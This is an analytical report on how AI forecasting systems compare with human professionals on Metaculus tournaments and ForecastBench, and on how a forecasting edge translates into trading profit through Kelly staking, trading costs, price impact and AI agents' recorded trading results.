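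The head-to-head score on such a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. Suppose the professionals give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 72%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.72/0.80), or about −11. If it doesn't, the bots score about +34, because they gave that result 28% and the professionals gave it 20%.

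| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 is a large deficit. The bots would get it if they gave a 57% chance to events that happened and the professionals gave the same events 70%. They would get −1.25 if they gave about 69% instead.

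The bots did not gain on the professionals in the first year, and after the Q2 2025 tournament Metaculus saw "no clear trend emerging". By the next comparison, in spring 2026, the gap had nearly closed, as Wilson reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). The professionals still did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This may be because the professionals were more confident. As in the example above, they would then win most of the time but lose more heavily when they were wrong.

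Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) put the professionals ahead by only 0.26 points. The p-value was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove the teams were equal, because the p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. The table's summer interval is calculated from that margin. The summer result is closer to zero than the spring one, but less precise.

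Individual bots were further behind. In spring, the leading bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, compared with −1.25 for the ten bots combined. When Metaculus ranked bots and professionals individually on the shared spring questions, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In the summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. The design probably explains part of the difference between the team and individual results. Each professional's forecast already drew on the group, because professionals could see their nine colleagues' forecasts, whereas the bots worked alone, so combining them pooled research they had not shared.

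But adding more bots helps only up to a point. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger ones did worse. Combining forecasts cancels errors that differ between forecasters but not errors they share, and the median of a large group reflects its middle rather than its best members. If ten excellent bots give an event a 90% chance while 264 ordinary ones cluster around 70%, the median will be near 70%. Many of the bots are ordinary on purpose, since Metaculus entered more than 60 of its own in spring that ran the same prompt on different language models to compare the models.

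### Whether progress is levelling off

The bots' score rose from −20 to about −1 and then barely changed. They could be starting to plateau at the human level, or they could be on course to surpass it.

One flat season is weak evidence of a ceiling. The bots' score also did not improve between Q3 2024 and Q2 2025, while the underlying models were getting better, and then it rose by almost 19 points. Zero on this scale is only the score of ten particular people. If there were a real ceiling, scores would stay about the same for several seasons despite much better models.

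Even a clear superhuman advantage could be hard to detect. Alexander's most cautious guess at the ceiling implied that the best possible AI would typically differ from a 50% forecast by 14 percentage points. Bots with that advantage over the professionals on evenly balanced questions would score only about +4. The spring tournament had a margin of error of 3.6 points, so it could barely have detected such a lead, and the summer tournament probably would have missed it. Alexander's chess comparison implied a typical difference of 24 percentage points, which corresponds to a score of about +12. Either tournament would have detected a lead that large, so the bots do not seem to have it yet.

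There are some signs that forecasting systems can still improve. Metaculus ran eight language models at a standard setting and with more reasoning effort, and all eight did better with more reasoning. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 against other bots from 4.6 to 11.3. Builders also seem to gain more from the systems around the models than they used to. Metaculus's best simple bot, which gave one prompt to OpenAI's o3 model, came second out of 96 in Q2 2025, while its best simple bot in spring 2026 came 18th out of 173. These improvements were all below the level of the best humans, and returns may fall above it.

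The forecaster Robert de Neufville argued that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind a year later, during 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he attributes AI's advantage largely to how much research it can do. For one question, a system from the startup Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. He also lists weaknesses that look fixable, such as web pages the systems can't read, and takes them as a sign that AI is not near its limit. He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the weaknesses are specific enough for others to check.

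He adds that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so the human level partly reflects the help of AI tools and may rise as they improve. If it does, a score that stays near zero could hide progress by both AI and human forecasters.

### The Metaculus Cup

AI has succeeded more visibly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions open to both people and bots. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

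The Cup is weaker evidence than the comparison of teams. It has few questions and many entrants, so the winner is usually both good and lucky. As more AI systems enter, one of them becomes more likely to win even if none is better than the best person. While the summer Cup was still running, de Neufville called Cup performances "exhibition results". In Metaculus's own summer tournament, four professionals finished ahead of every bot. According to Metaculus, the next Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

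### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated statistics. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives the example of whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average. The other half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, which come from four forecasting and betting sites.

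In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines forecasts from several models. There was no significant difference between its accuracy and that of the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

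According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the human score comes from 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts once, on July 21, 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on adjusting for how hard each set was. The human sample is also small. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been resolved by August 2026, yet together they count as much toward the overall score as the 521 dataset questions.

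A week after the announcement, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied with *Not So Fast*. It objected that improving machines were being compared with a fixed human baseline, and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little updating, although research shows that teams do better. It also said that some of the supposedly difficult market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, were easy to answer from a database.

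These criticisms of ForecastBench are fair, but Metaculus's tournaments avoid the most important ones. The professionals there answer fresh questions and can talk to each other, and the bots still nearly matched them in 2026. Good Judgment had cited those tournaments as evidence that people led "by a large margin". That was true of the results available in July, but Metaculus published the spring results in September. The tournament questions all resolve within months, so they provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

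The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published any results by early December. Alexander (2026), who had recently talked to people at the institute, was still citing the July announcement in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on November 19. He wrote that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. If so, a forecasting company would have little time to exploit an improvement before anyone could rent a similar system.

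### What a forecaster scores by copying the price

Good Judgment raised another objection that matters more for trading. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see a market price along with the question, and the institute had found earlier that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A model like that may be adding almost nothing to the information already in the price.

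In August, Dominus tried to measure how much forecasters add, using 423,396 forecasts on market questions that had since been resolved. ForecastBench's adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast is due, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. If the price is 60% and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.16. A forecaster who answered 70% has a squared error of 0.09 and an adjusted score of −0.07.

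ForecastBench then converts the average adjusted score, A, into an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C))

C, the market's average squared error, was 0.0769 in August. The superforecasters' average adjusted score, A, was −0.0173, so A + C was 0.0596 and their index was 75.6.

Someone who copied the due-date price would have an A of zero and an index of 72.3. The price that ForecastBench supplies is ten days older and has an average squared error about 0.0076 higher, so copying it gives an index of 70.9. Dominus calls this score the copier line, and a forecaster has to exceed it to show that they have added something to the price they saw.

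| Forecast | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copy of the supplied price | 70.9 |
| Copy of the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without seeing a market price, the models that ForecastBench runs itself did little better than answering 50% every time. They did far better when shown the price, but would have done better still by repeating it. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored at or below the score for copying the market price.

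Forecasters fall below the line because changing a good price lowers their expected score unless they have a good reason for the change. Suppose the price is 60% and a forecaster is considering 70%. Switching improves their expected score only if the true chance is above 65%, more than halfway to the new answer. Moving prices up or down by ten points at random raises the average squared error by 0.01. For someone who otherwise copies the market price, that would lower the score from 70.9 to about 69.3. ForecastBench's own models did about as badly as someone who moved every price by 13 points at random.

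Some entries stayed close to the market. One anonymous system's forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price 67% of the time. Dominus warns that this doesn't prove copying, because an independent forecaster might reach the same number. The superforecasters also had the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right".

### Whether anyone beat the market

Dominus next tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. It repeatedly drew random samples from each entry's questions to measure how much the entry's average score depended on which questions it got. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

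Dominus slightly overstates the result by describing the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. The test used ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare forecasts with the later and more accurate due-date price. An entry that copied the older price exactly could have been among the 442 if it had answered enough questions. The comparison is reasonable for systems that can search the web, since they may be able to find the current price. Many of the entries are also old or simple models, so the total is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

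The correction matters because some forecasters will seem to beat the market by luck. Dominus counts 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market. If none of the 90 had a real advantage, about 2.2 would still pass an ordinary test for beating it. Two entries passed, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries. For a single winner among 527 entries to count as a discovery, its p-value would have to be below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, and Cassi's is forty times that limit.

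No entry could have passed the test alone, however good it was. Dominus drew 2,000 samples per entry, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.0005, and at least six entries would have needed that p-value for any of them to remain significant after the correction. More samples would not have made Cassi's result significant, because its p-value was well above the minimum.

Cassi and the superforecasters still deserve attention because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests, and a test of two forecasters chosen in advance doesn't need to correct for 527 forecasters. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who had earned their reputation before ForecastBench existed. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi because it was doing so well on the same leaderboard, and probably on many of the same questions. Testing a leader on the results that put it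 in the lead will exaggerate its skill, so a convincing test of Cassi would use only questions that it answered after July.

The estimates of any advantage are also very imprecise. If a forecaster is well calibrated and takes the market price into account, their improvement over the market in squared error equals the average squared distance between their forecasts and the prices. The superforecasters' improvement of 0.0173 would then mean that they typically disagreed with the market by 13 percentage points and were right to do so, which would be a very large edge for a trader. But the confidence interval runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, which corresponds to typical disagreements of 4 to 19 points. For Cassi, the range is about 7 to 20 points.

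These results also can't establish whether Cassi or the superforecasters are better. Cassi's average adjusted score was only 0.0047 higher, and the two answered different questions. Dominus found that forecasters in general do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%, so the mix of questions can affect a score, although correcting for the mix barely changed the superforecasters' result. Comparing index values from different dates is less reliable. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August without any change in their forecasts, because the market's average error on the growing pool of questions had risen.

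Even a proven advantage on ForecastBench would not translate directly into money. The benchmark takes its market questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Polymarket's traders risk real money, but Manifold uses play money, and the other two collect forecasts rather than run an exchange. On about half of the questions, the price was within five points of 0 or 100%, which left little room to improve on it.

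### A test on interest rates

According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market in forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, with controls to stop the AI from using knowledge of the outcomes. The AI was about as accurate as the market, which professional investors watch closely. Before the April 2026 meeting, the AI wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", which helps explain the similar accuracy. An AI that follows the market this closely will look expert, but it will rarely find a reason to bet against the price.

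Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on interest-rate decisions. Its main example is the September 2025 rate cut, which they were certain would happen when market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. One meeting is weak evidence, because even if a market probability of 92% is exactly right, a forecaster who always answers 100% will score better than the market about eleven times out of twelve.

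## How a better forecast becomes profit

When an AI's estimates are better than the market's, its profit depends on how much it stakes, what it pays to trade, how far its own orders move the price, and how many such bets it can find. Profit is not proportional to accuracy at any of these steps.

### The Kelly stake

To maximise expected profit, a trader would stake everything on every favourable bet. If a 50-cent contract has a 54% chance of paying out, staking everything raises expected wealth by 8%. But after ten such bets, the trader has only a 0.2% chance of having any money left. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked instead which stake makes a gambler's capital grow fastest over a long series of bets.

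Let q be the price of a contract that pays one dollar, p the true probability that it pays, and f the share of capital that the trader stakes. Each dollar of capital becomes 1 − f + f/q if the event happens and 1 − f if it doesn't. Gains and losses multiply when the trader reinvests, so the quantity to maximise is the expected logarithm of capital:

G(f) = p ln(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stake, known as the Kelly stake:

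f = (p − q)/(1 − q)

With this stake, a win multiplies capital by p/q and a loss multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The growth per bet is therefore

G = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If p is below q, the trader bets against the event and the same formulas apply to the opposite contract.

At a price of 50 cents and a true chance of 54%, the trader stakes 8% of their capital, and the capital grows by about 0.32% per bet. With a true chance of 58%, the stake is 16% and the growth is 1.29%. Doubling the edge therefore quadruples growth, because the trader earns more on each dollar staked and also stakes more. For a small edge e at price q, growth is roughly e²/(2q(1 − q)), or 2e² at a price of 50 cents.

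Alexander's most cautious guess implied that the best possible AI would typically disagree with a 50-cent price by 14 cents. If the AI is calibrated, its capital would grow by about 4% per bet. After a hundred such bets in succession, it would typically have about 50 times its starting capital, compared with 1.4 times for a trader with a 4-cent edge. Small-sounding gains in accuracy can therefore be worth a lot to a lone trader with little money. The yearly return also depends on how often the trader can bet. A single 14-cent edge on a contract that takes a year to pay out adds only 4% in that year, while an 8-cent edge every week would nearly double the trader's money.

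Growth is related to two measures from earlier sections. Kelly showed that at fair odds, the growth rate in bits equals the information the gambler has about the outcome. In the market with three-day cycles, a trader with a two-day memory could bet everything on each third move at even odds and double their money every three days. Their capital would grow by a third of a bit per day, which equals the predictable information in that market. The head-to-head score on Metaculus is 100 times the change in the natural logarithm of a Kelly bettor's capital if they could bet at the other side's probabilities. A bot that averaged +4 against market prices would therefore grow its capital by about 4% per bet, before costs.

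### Trading costs

Racetracks keep a share of the money bet. Kelly found that if no bet has a positive expected return after that deduction, the gambler should not bet. Exchange fees have the same effect. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives the fee on Kalshi, a US prediction market, as 7% × price × (1 − price) per contract for a trader who accepts an existing offer. That is 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents and 0.63 cents at 90 cents. A trader who posts an offer and waits pays a quarter as much, but may never find anyone to accept it. Buyers also usually pay slightly more than sellers receive, so a total cost of 2 cents on a 50-cent contract is realistic.

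With that cost, the trader in effect pays 52 cents.

| Edge before costs | Growth per bet, no costs | Growth per bet, 2-cent cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 0.08% | 0 |
| 4 cents | 0.32% | 0.08% |
| 8 cents | 1.29% | 0.73% |
| 14 cents | 3.97% | 2.93% |

When trading costs 2 cents, a forecaster whose edge is never more than 2 cents could be more accurate than the market for years and never find a bet worth making. Above that threshold, growth rises roughly with the square of the edge left after costs. Without costs, going from a 4-cent edge to an 8-cent one would multiply growth by about four. With the 2-cent cost, it multiplies growth by about nine, because the edge left after costs triples from 2 cents to 6.

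Costs also favour an AI with a few large edges over one with many small ones. An AI with a 14-cent edge on every contract loses about a quarter of its growth to a 2-cent cost. Another AI, about equally accurate, agrees with the market on nine contracts out of ten and has a 45-cent edge on the tenth. It loses only about 7% of its growth to the same cost.

Arora and Malpani replayed the trading in four Kalshi events to see how different strategies would have done after fees. An agent running GPT-4.1 nano, a small and old language model, traded 2,077 contracts and lost $111. Fees on that many contracts would be at most about $36, so most of the loss came from bad trades. A simple rule that bet on prices returning to their recent average, mostly by posting offers and waiting, gained $67. Almost all of that profit came from one Bitcoin event, so the replay is not good evidence that the rule works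 in general.

### When the trader's estimate is wrong

The Kelly formula assumes that the trader knows the true probability. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and its true chance of paying out is 54%, but the trader believes it is 58%. They stake 16% of their capital instead of 8%, and their growth falls to about zero. With an even higher estimate, they would lose money over time, despite being right that the contract was too cheap.

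Meister (2024), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, analyses such mistakes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. G, as given above, is the divergence of the price from the true probability. A trader who bets on a mistaken estimate gets G minus the divergence of that estimate from the true probability. A trader who stakes the full Kelly amount therefore makes money in the long run only if their estimates are closer to the truth than prices are.

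The loss grows with the square of the error. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) finds this pattern in several simple betting models and calls it the error-squared principle. Near a price of 50 cents, the error reduces average growth from 2e² to about 2(e² − τ²), where e is now the typical size of the true edge and τ is the typical size of the trader's error. If the two are equal, the trader's capital doesn't grow.

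The usual remedy is to stake less. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) reports that many gamblers stake half the Kelly amount. In the paper's tests on horse races, a method that allowed for errors in the probabilities earned the highest returns while staking much less than the standard formula prescribes. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that a trader who stakes a share λ of the Kelly amount is making the full Kelly bet on a mixture of their own estimate and the market price, with weights λ and 1 − λ.

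Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, derives the best share as

λ = s²/(s² + τ²),

where s is the typical size of the true edge. If prices are typically wrong by 4 points, and the trader's estimates are also typically wrong by 4 points in unrelated ways, the best share is one half. Growth is then about 0.16% per bet near a price of 50 cents. The same trader would get zero growth with full Kelly stakes, and 0.32% if they knew the true probabilities.

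A forecaster can even profit while being less accurate than the market, because averaging two estimates with unrelated errors can give a better estimate than either. If the market is typically wrong by 4 points and the trader by 6, the best average gives the trader's estimate about 31% of the weight, and the trader's bankroll grows by about 0.1% per bet before costs. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) finds that profits rise as a trader's estimates become less correlated with the market's, if their other properties stay the same. An AI with independent views may therefore find more profitable bets than a more accurate one that mostly copies the price.

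### How much money an edge can absorb

A trader whose capital grows by 4% per bet would turn $10,000 into $1 million in about 116 bets. The next Kelly stake would be $280,000, which in a thinly traded market could push the price past the trader's own estimate. From then on, the market's size limits the trader more than their capital does.

Kelly recognised that the rule depends on reinvestment. He imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings, and who should therefore put the dollar on the bet with the highest expected profit. A trader with plenty of capital also has reason to maximise expected profit, if the risk of each trade is small compared with their wealth. They choose the position with the highest expected profit after accounting for its effect on the price.

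Under the square-root law of price impact, a large order in a financial market typically moves the price by about Y × s × √(Q/V). Here Q is the order's size in dollars, s is the asset's daily volatility (the typical size of its daily price change), V is the dollar value traded per day, and Y is a constant near 1. If a share's daily volatility is 2%, buying 1% of a day's volume raises its price by about 0.2%.

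Suppose the trader expects a return of a on each dollar before price impact. If the whole order pays the final impact, the expected profit is

aQ − YsQ^1.5/V^0.5.

Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives a = 1.5Ys√(Q/V), so the best position is

Q = (4/9) × V × a²/(Y²s²).

At that position, price impact consumes two thirds of the edge, so the trader keeps a/3 on each dollar. The maximum profit is therefore

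(4/27) × V × a³/(Y²s²).

Profit grows with the cube of the edge because the best position grows with the square of the edge and the profit on each dollar grows in proportion to the edge. But profit grows only in proportion to volume. For a share with 2% daily volatility and $1 billion of daily trading, the formulas give these results when Y = 1.

| Edge | Best position | Share of daily volume | Expected profit |
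|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.1 million | 0.11% | $370 |
| 0.2% | $4.4 million | 0.44% | $3,000 |
| 1% | $111 million | 11% | $370,000 |

Doubling the edge makes the trade eight times as profitable, while finding an equally mispriced share with twice the trading volume only doubles the profit. Fixed costs take a larger share of the profit when the edge is small. If fees and the gap between buying and selling prices cost 0.05%, profit on the 0.1% edge falls by seven eighths, to about $46, while profit on the 1% edge falls by only 14%.

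Overestimating the edge also reduces profit more here than underestimating it by the same amount. A trader who overestimates the edge by 50% takes a position 2.25 times the best size and makes no profit, while one who underestimates it by 50% still makes half the maximum. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey et al., 2023) finds a similar asymmetry. Overestimating how quickly price impact levels off or fades can turn a profit into a loss, whereas underestimating it only reduces the profit. In a simulated market in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026), raising the position limit of a strategy with a genuine signal always increased its profit if its trades did not affect prices. When its trades did affect prices, profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain size.

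The square-root law, under which price impact is proportional to order size raised to the power 0.5, has good support. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) covers every trading account and every liquid stock on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. The measured power averaged 0.489 across stocks and 0.493 across traders, and the variation around those averages was about what chance would produce. Earlier estimates had varied more. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) cites powers of about 0.5 for Madrid and 0.7 for London.

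*The "double" square-root law* (2025), also using Tokyo data, presents evidence that the law has a mechanical origin, meaning that trading itself moves the price regardless of the information behind the order. If so, a superhuman forecaster's orders would move prices about as much as anyone else's orders of the same size.

The constant Y is less certain than the power. Sato and Kanazawa found that it averaged 0.84 across stocks and 1.5 across traders. Profit depends on 1/Y², so the $370,000 trade would make about $520,000 if Y were 0.84 and $160,000 if it were 1.5. The formula also applies the final impact to the whole order, although the first part trades at a better price. The dollar figures are therefore rough, particularly for the 1% edge, because that trade requires slightly more than 10% of a day's volume, and the futures orders that Hey and colleagues used to estimate impact were no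 larger than 10%. An AI that traded skilfully enough to reduce Y by 30% would double its profit without forecasting any better.

### Many small bets

A trader who could find a 0.1% edge, worth $370 each time, in a thousand such shares on each of 250 trading days would expect to make about $93 million a year. Expected profits add up whether or not the bets are related, but the risk is much lower if the bets are independent, because their gains and losses tend to cancel.

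Richard Grinold expressed this in 1989 in what investors call the fundamental law of active management. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, gives it as

IR = IC × √BR.

The information ratio (IR) is the return above a benchmark divided by the typical variation in that excess return. The information coefficient (IC) measures skill as the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Breadth (BR) is the number of independent bets. Doubling skill raises the IR as much as making four times as many independent bets.

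The bettor in the first section who won 50.5% of a million even-odds bets had an IC of only 0.01. Multiplying that by the square root of a million gives a ratio of 10, so the expected gain was ten times the typical swing. An AI that can study thousands of companies at once might therefore earn steady profits with little skill on each one.

Correlation between bets greatly reduces the benefit of making more of them. With an information coefficient of 0.02 and 2,500 independent bets, the multiplier is √2,500 = 50 and the information ratio is 0.02 × 50 = 1. Menchero considers shares that also respond to a common influence whose volatility is 5% of each share's independent volatility. If the trader's forecasts line up with that influence, the multiplier falls below 20 and the ratio falls below 0.4, so the 2,500 bets are equivalent to only about 350 independent ones. In this model the multiplier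 stays below 20 however many shares the trader adds.

Traders should also stake less on each contract when the contracts are correlated. Suppose a trader has a 4-cent edge on each of ten 50-cent contracts. If the contracts are independent, the trader can stake close to 8% of their capital on each. If all ten win or lose together, they amount to one bet, and the trader should stake 8% in total. Staking 8% on each would put 80% of the capital on a single 54% chance. A trader who repeated this would typically lose about a third of their capital per round, even though every contract was underpriced.

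Adding bets can also introduce errors. *Estimation Error and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, by Michaud, Esch and Michaud, uses simulations to argue that Grinold's law ignores errors in the estimates, so following it by adding securities or trading more often can be self-defeating. CFA Institute's *Analysis of Active Portfolio Management* (2025) says the law is also limited in practice because investors don't know their skill in advance and the number of independent decisions is hard to define. A large number of trades is therefore weak evidence that a strategy is safe, unless the trader knows how the trades are related.

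### One set of forecasts, five trading rules

In July 2026, *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much selection and sizing matter when the forecasts stay the same. It used archived forecasts from Raven-Agent, the researchers' AI trading system on the prediction market Polymarket. It applied five trading rules to the same markets, prices and forecast probabilities, and valued any unresolved contracts at their market price on a fixed date.

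The simplest rule staked $10 whenever the forecast was above the price. A second made the same trades but staked more where the supposed edge was larger. A third staked $10 only if the edge exceeded five points. The last two used Raven-Agent's own filters, which rejected trades with outdated prices, low confidence, too few available contracts or too much money already staked on the same event. One of these staked $10 per trade, and the other used Raven-Agent's sizing, which starts from a quarter of the Kelly amount and applies risk limits.

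| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every apparent edge | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to 3.2% |
| Stakes proportional to edge | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 on edges above five points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to 6.8% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, $10 stakes | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to 11.5% |
| Raven-Agent's filters and sizing | 42 | +15.9% | 3.8% to 30.0% |

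The second rule did so badly because some of the largest apparent edges were the forecaster's worst mistakes. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. In one case, the market price implied about a 35% chance that crude oil would not reach $100 by the end of March, while Raven-Agent's forecast was 82%. Under the Kelly formula, a trader would stake 72% of their capital on that disagreement, and a quarter of the Kelly amount is 18%. A forecaster with this record should have given its estimates much less weight.

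The experiment clearly shows that the same forecasts can produce very different returns, but it is much weaker evidence that Raven-Agent's rule is profitable. With equal stakes, its 42 selected trades lost money, so the profit came entirely from staking more on the trades that did well. Removing any one trade left the return between 12.7% and 19.0%, so the result did not depend on a single lucky bet. But the confidence interval was calculated as if the trades were independent, so it may be too narrow if several depended on the same news.

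Wang and colleagues also added 90 trades from an earlier version of the system. With $10 stakes, the combined 132 trades returned 5.9%, with a confidence interval from −4.5% to 16.1%. The researchers say this confirms the direction of the main result, but the main set lost 4.7% at the same stakes, so all of the combined profit came from the earlier trades. The larger sample also couldn't be used to test the sizing rule, because the earlier system had about a hundred times as much capital and the researchers left its original stakes out of the comparison.

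## What AI agents have earned by trading

Most published records of AI agents' trading show losses, or returns they could have had by holding the market, but the founders of two forecasting companies describe very large profits. Both accounts could be true, because the published records mostly concern general-purpose models with simple tools, while the founders run specialised systems and can choose which results to talk about.

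### Six models with $10,000 each

In the most direct test, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the current prices, its positions and a summary of its recent wins and losses. It could search the web, keep notes and trade, but could not put more than 15% of its account into one market. From February 9, the models also traded real money on Polymarket.

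| Model | Return on Kalshi | Trades on Kalshi | Settled Kalshi bets won | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | 0 (no trades) |

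All six models lost money on Kalshi, but this doesn't prove that they forecast worse than the market. Five of them lost between about $2.90 and $4.70 per trade. If trading costs 2 cents on a 50-cent contract, a trader with no skill loses 4% of each stake on average, so trades of about $75 to $120 would produce losses of that size. Average losses are larger on cheap contracts, which Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) found in *Makers and Takers* win too rarely to break even. These five models might therefore have been about as accurate as the market prices and lost their money to costs. Costs are a less plausible explanation for Grok 4.1 Fast, which lost about $24 per trade.

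The models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks, but that figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, which imply that the Kalshi accounts lost about 12% of their value after February 14. The models could search all of Polymarket for bets, so they may have chosen better ones. They may also have bet less on Polymarket, where Grok 4.20 made only 18 trades, and an account that stays mostly in cash can't lose much.

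Six accounts over eight weeks are a small sample, and their results weren't independent. On Kalshi the models could trade only 29 series of contracts, and between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets were about the weather, so a few surprising days could hurt all of them at once. Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead on February 6 after a 17-day run of correct predictions. Five days later it lost 9% of its account in about five hours, when several related bets settled against it.

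The same model had earlier made the only profitable real-money run on Kalshi that Zhang and colleagues recorded, gaining 10.9% in 23 days. They call its 55.2% win rate on settled bets in that run significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. But it made just 112 trades, and even if all of them had settled, 55.2% would be only about one standard error above 50%. 50% is also the wrong comparison, because the win rate needed to break even depends on the prices paid. When the model traded for longer, it lost 20%.

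Stronger models have since replaced all six. Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models with simulated money, and the results ranged from a 10.1% loss to a 6.0% gain, but the test lasted only three days, which is too short to draw conclusions from.

### Gains in simulation and on a live exchange

In *PolyBench*, Cheng, Liu and Long (2026) tested seven cheaper models on a much wider range of questions. They recorded Polymarket's prices and outstanding orders, along with related news, between February 6 and 12, 2026. They then had each model choose what to buy, and used the recorded orders to calculate what each purchase would have cost.

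Using real orders avoids a common mistake in simulated trading, which is to assume that trades happen at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. In a comment thread on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, a high-frequency trader gave the example of a market where the best buyer offers 20 cents and the cheapest seller wants 80. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 70% seems to have a 20-cent edge over the 50-cent midpoint, but would have to pay 80 cents to buy and so would expect to lose 10 cents.

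With stakes of up to $10, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash gained 17.6% on the money it invested and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gained 6.2%. The other five models lost between 9.2% and 25.2%. Both gains could easily be luck, because the average return per trade was only 0.02 times its standard deviation for MiMo and 0.01 times for Gemini. Each model made about 5,100 predictions. Even if every prediction had led to an independent trade, MiMo's result would be only about 1.4 standard errors above zero and Gemini's about 0.7. A few bets on unlikely events returned more than 1,000% each, which helps explain why the results varied so much. Three of the losing models lost far too steadily for bad luck to be a likely explanation.

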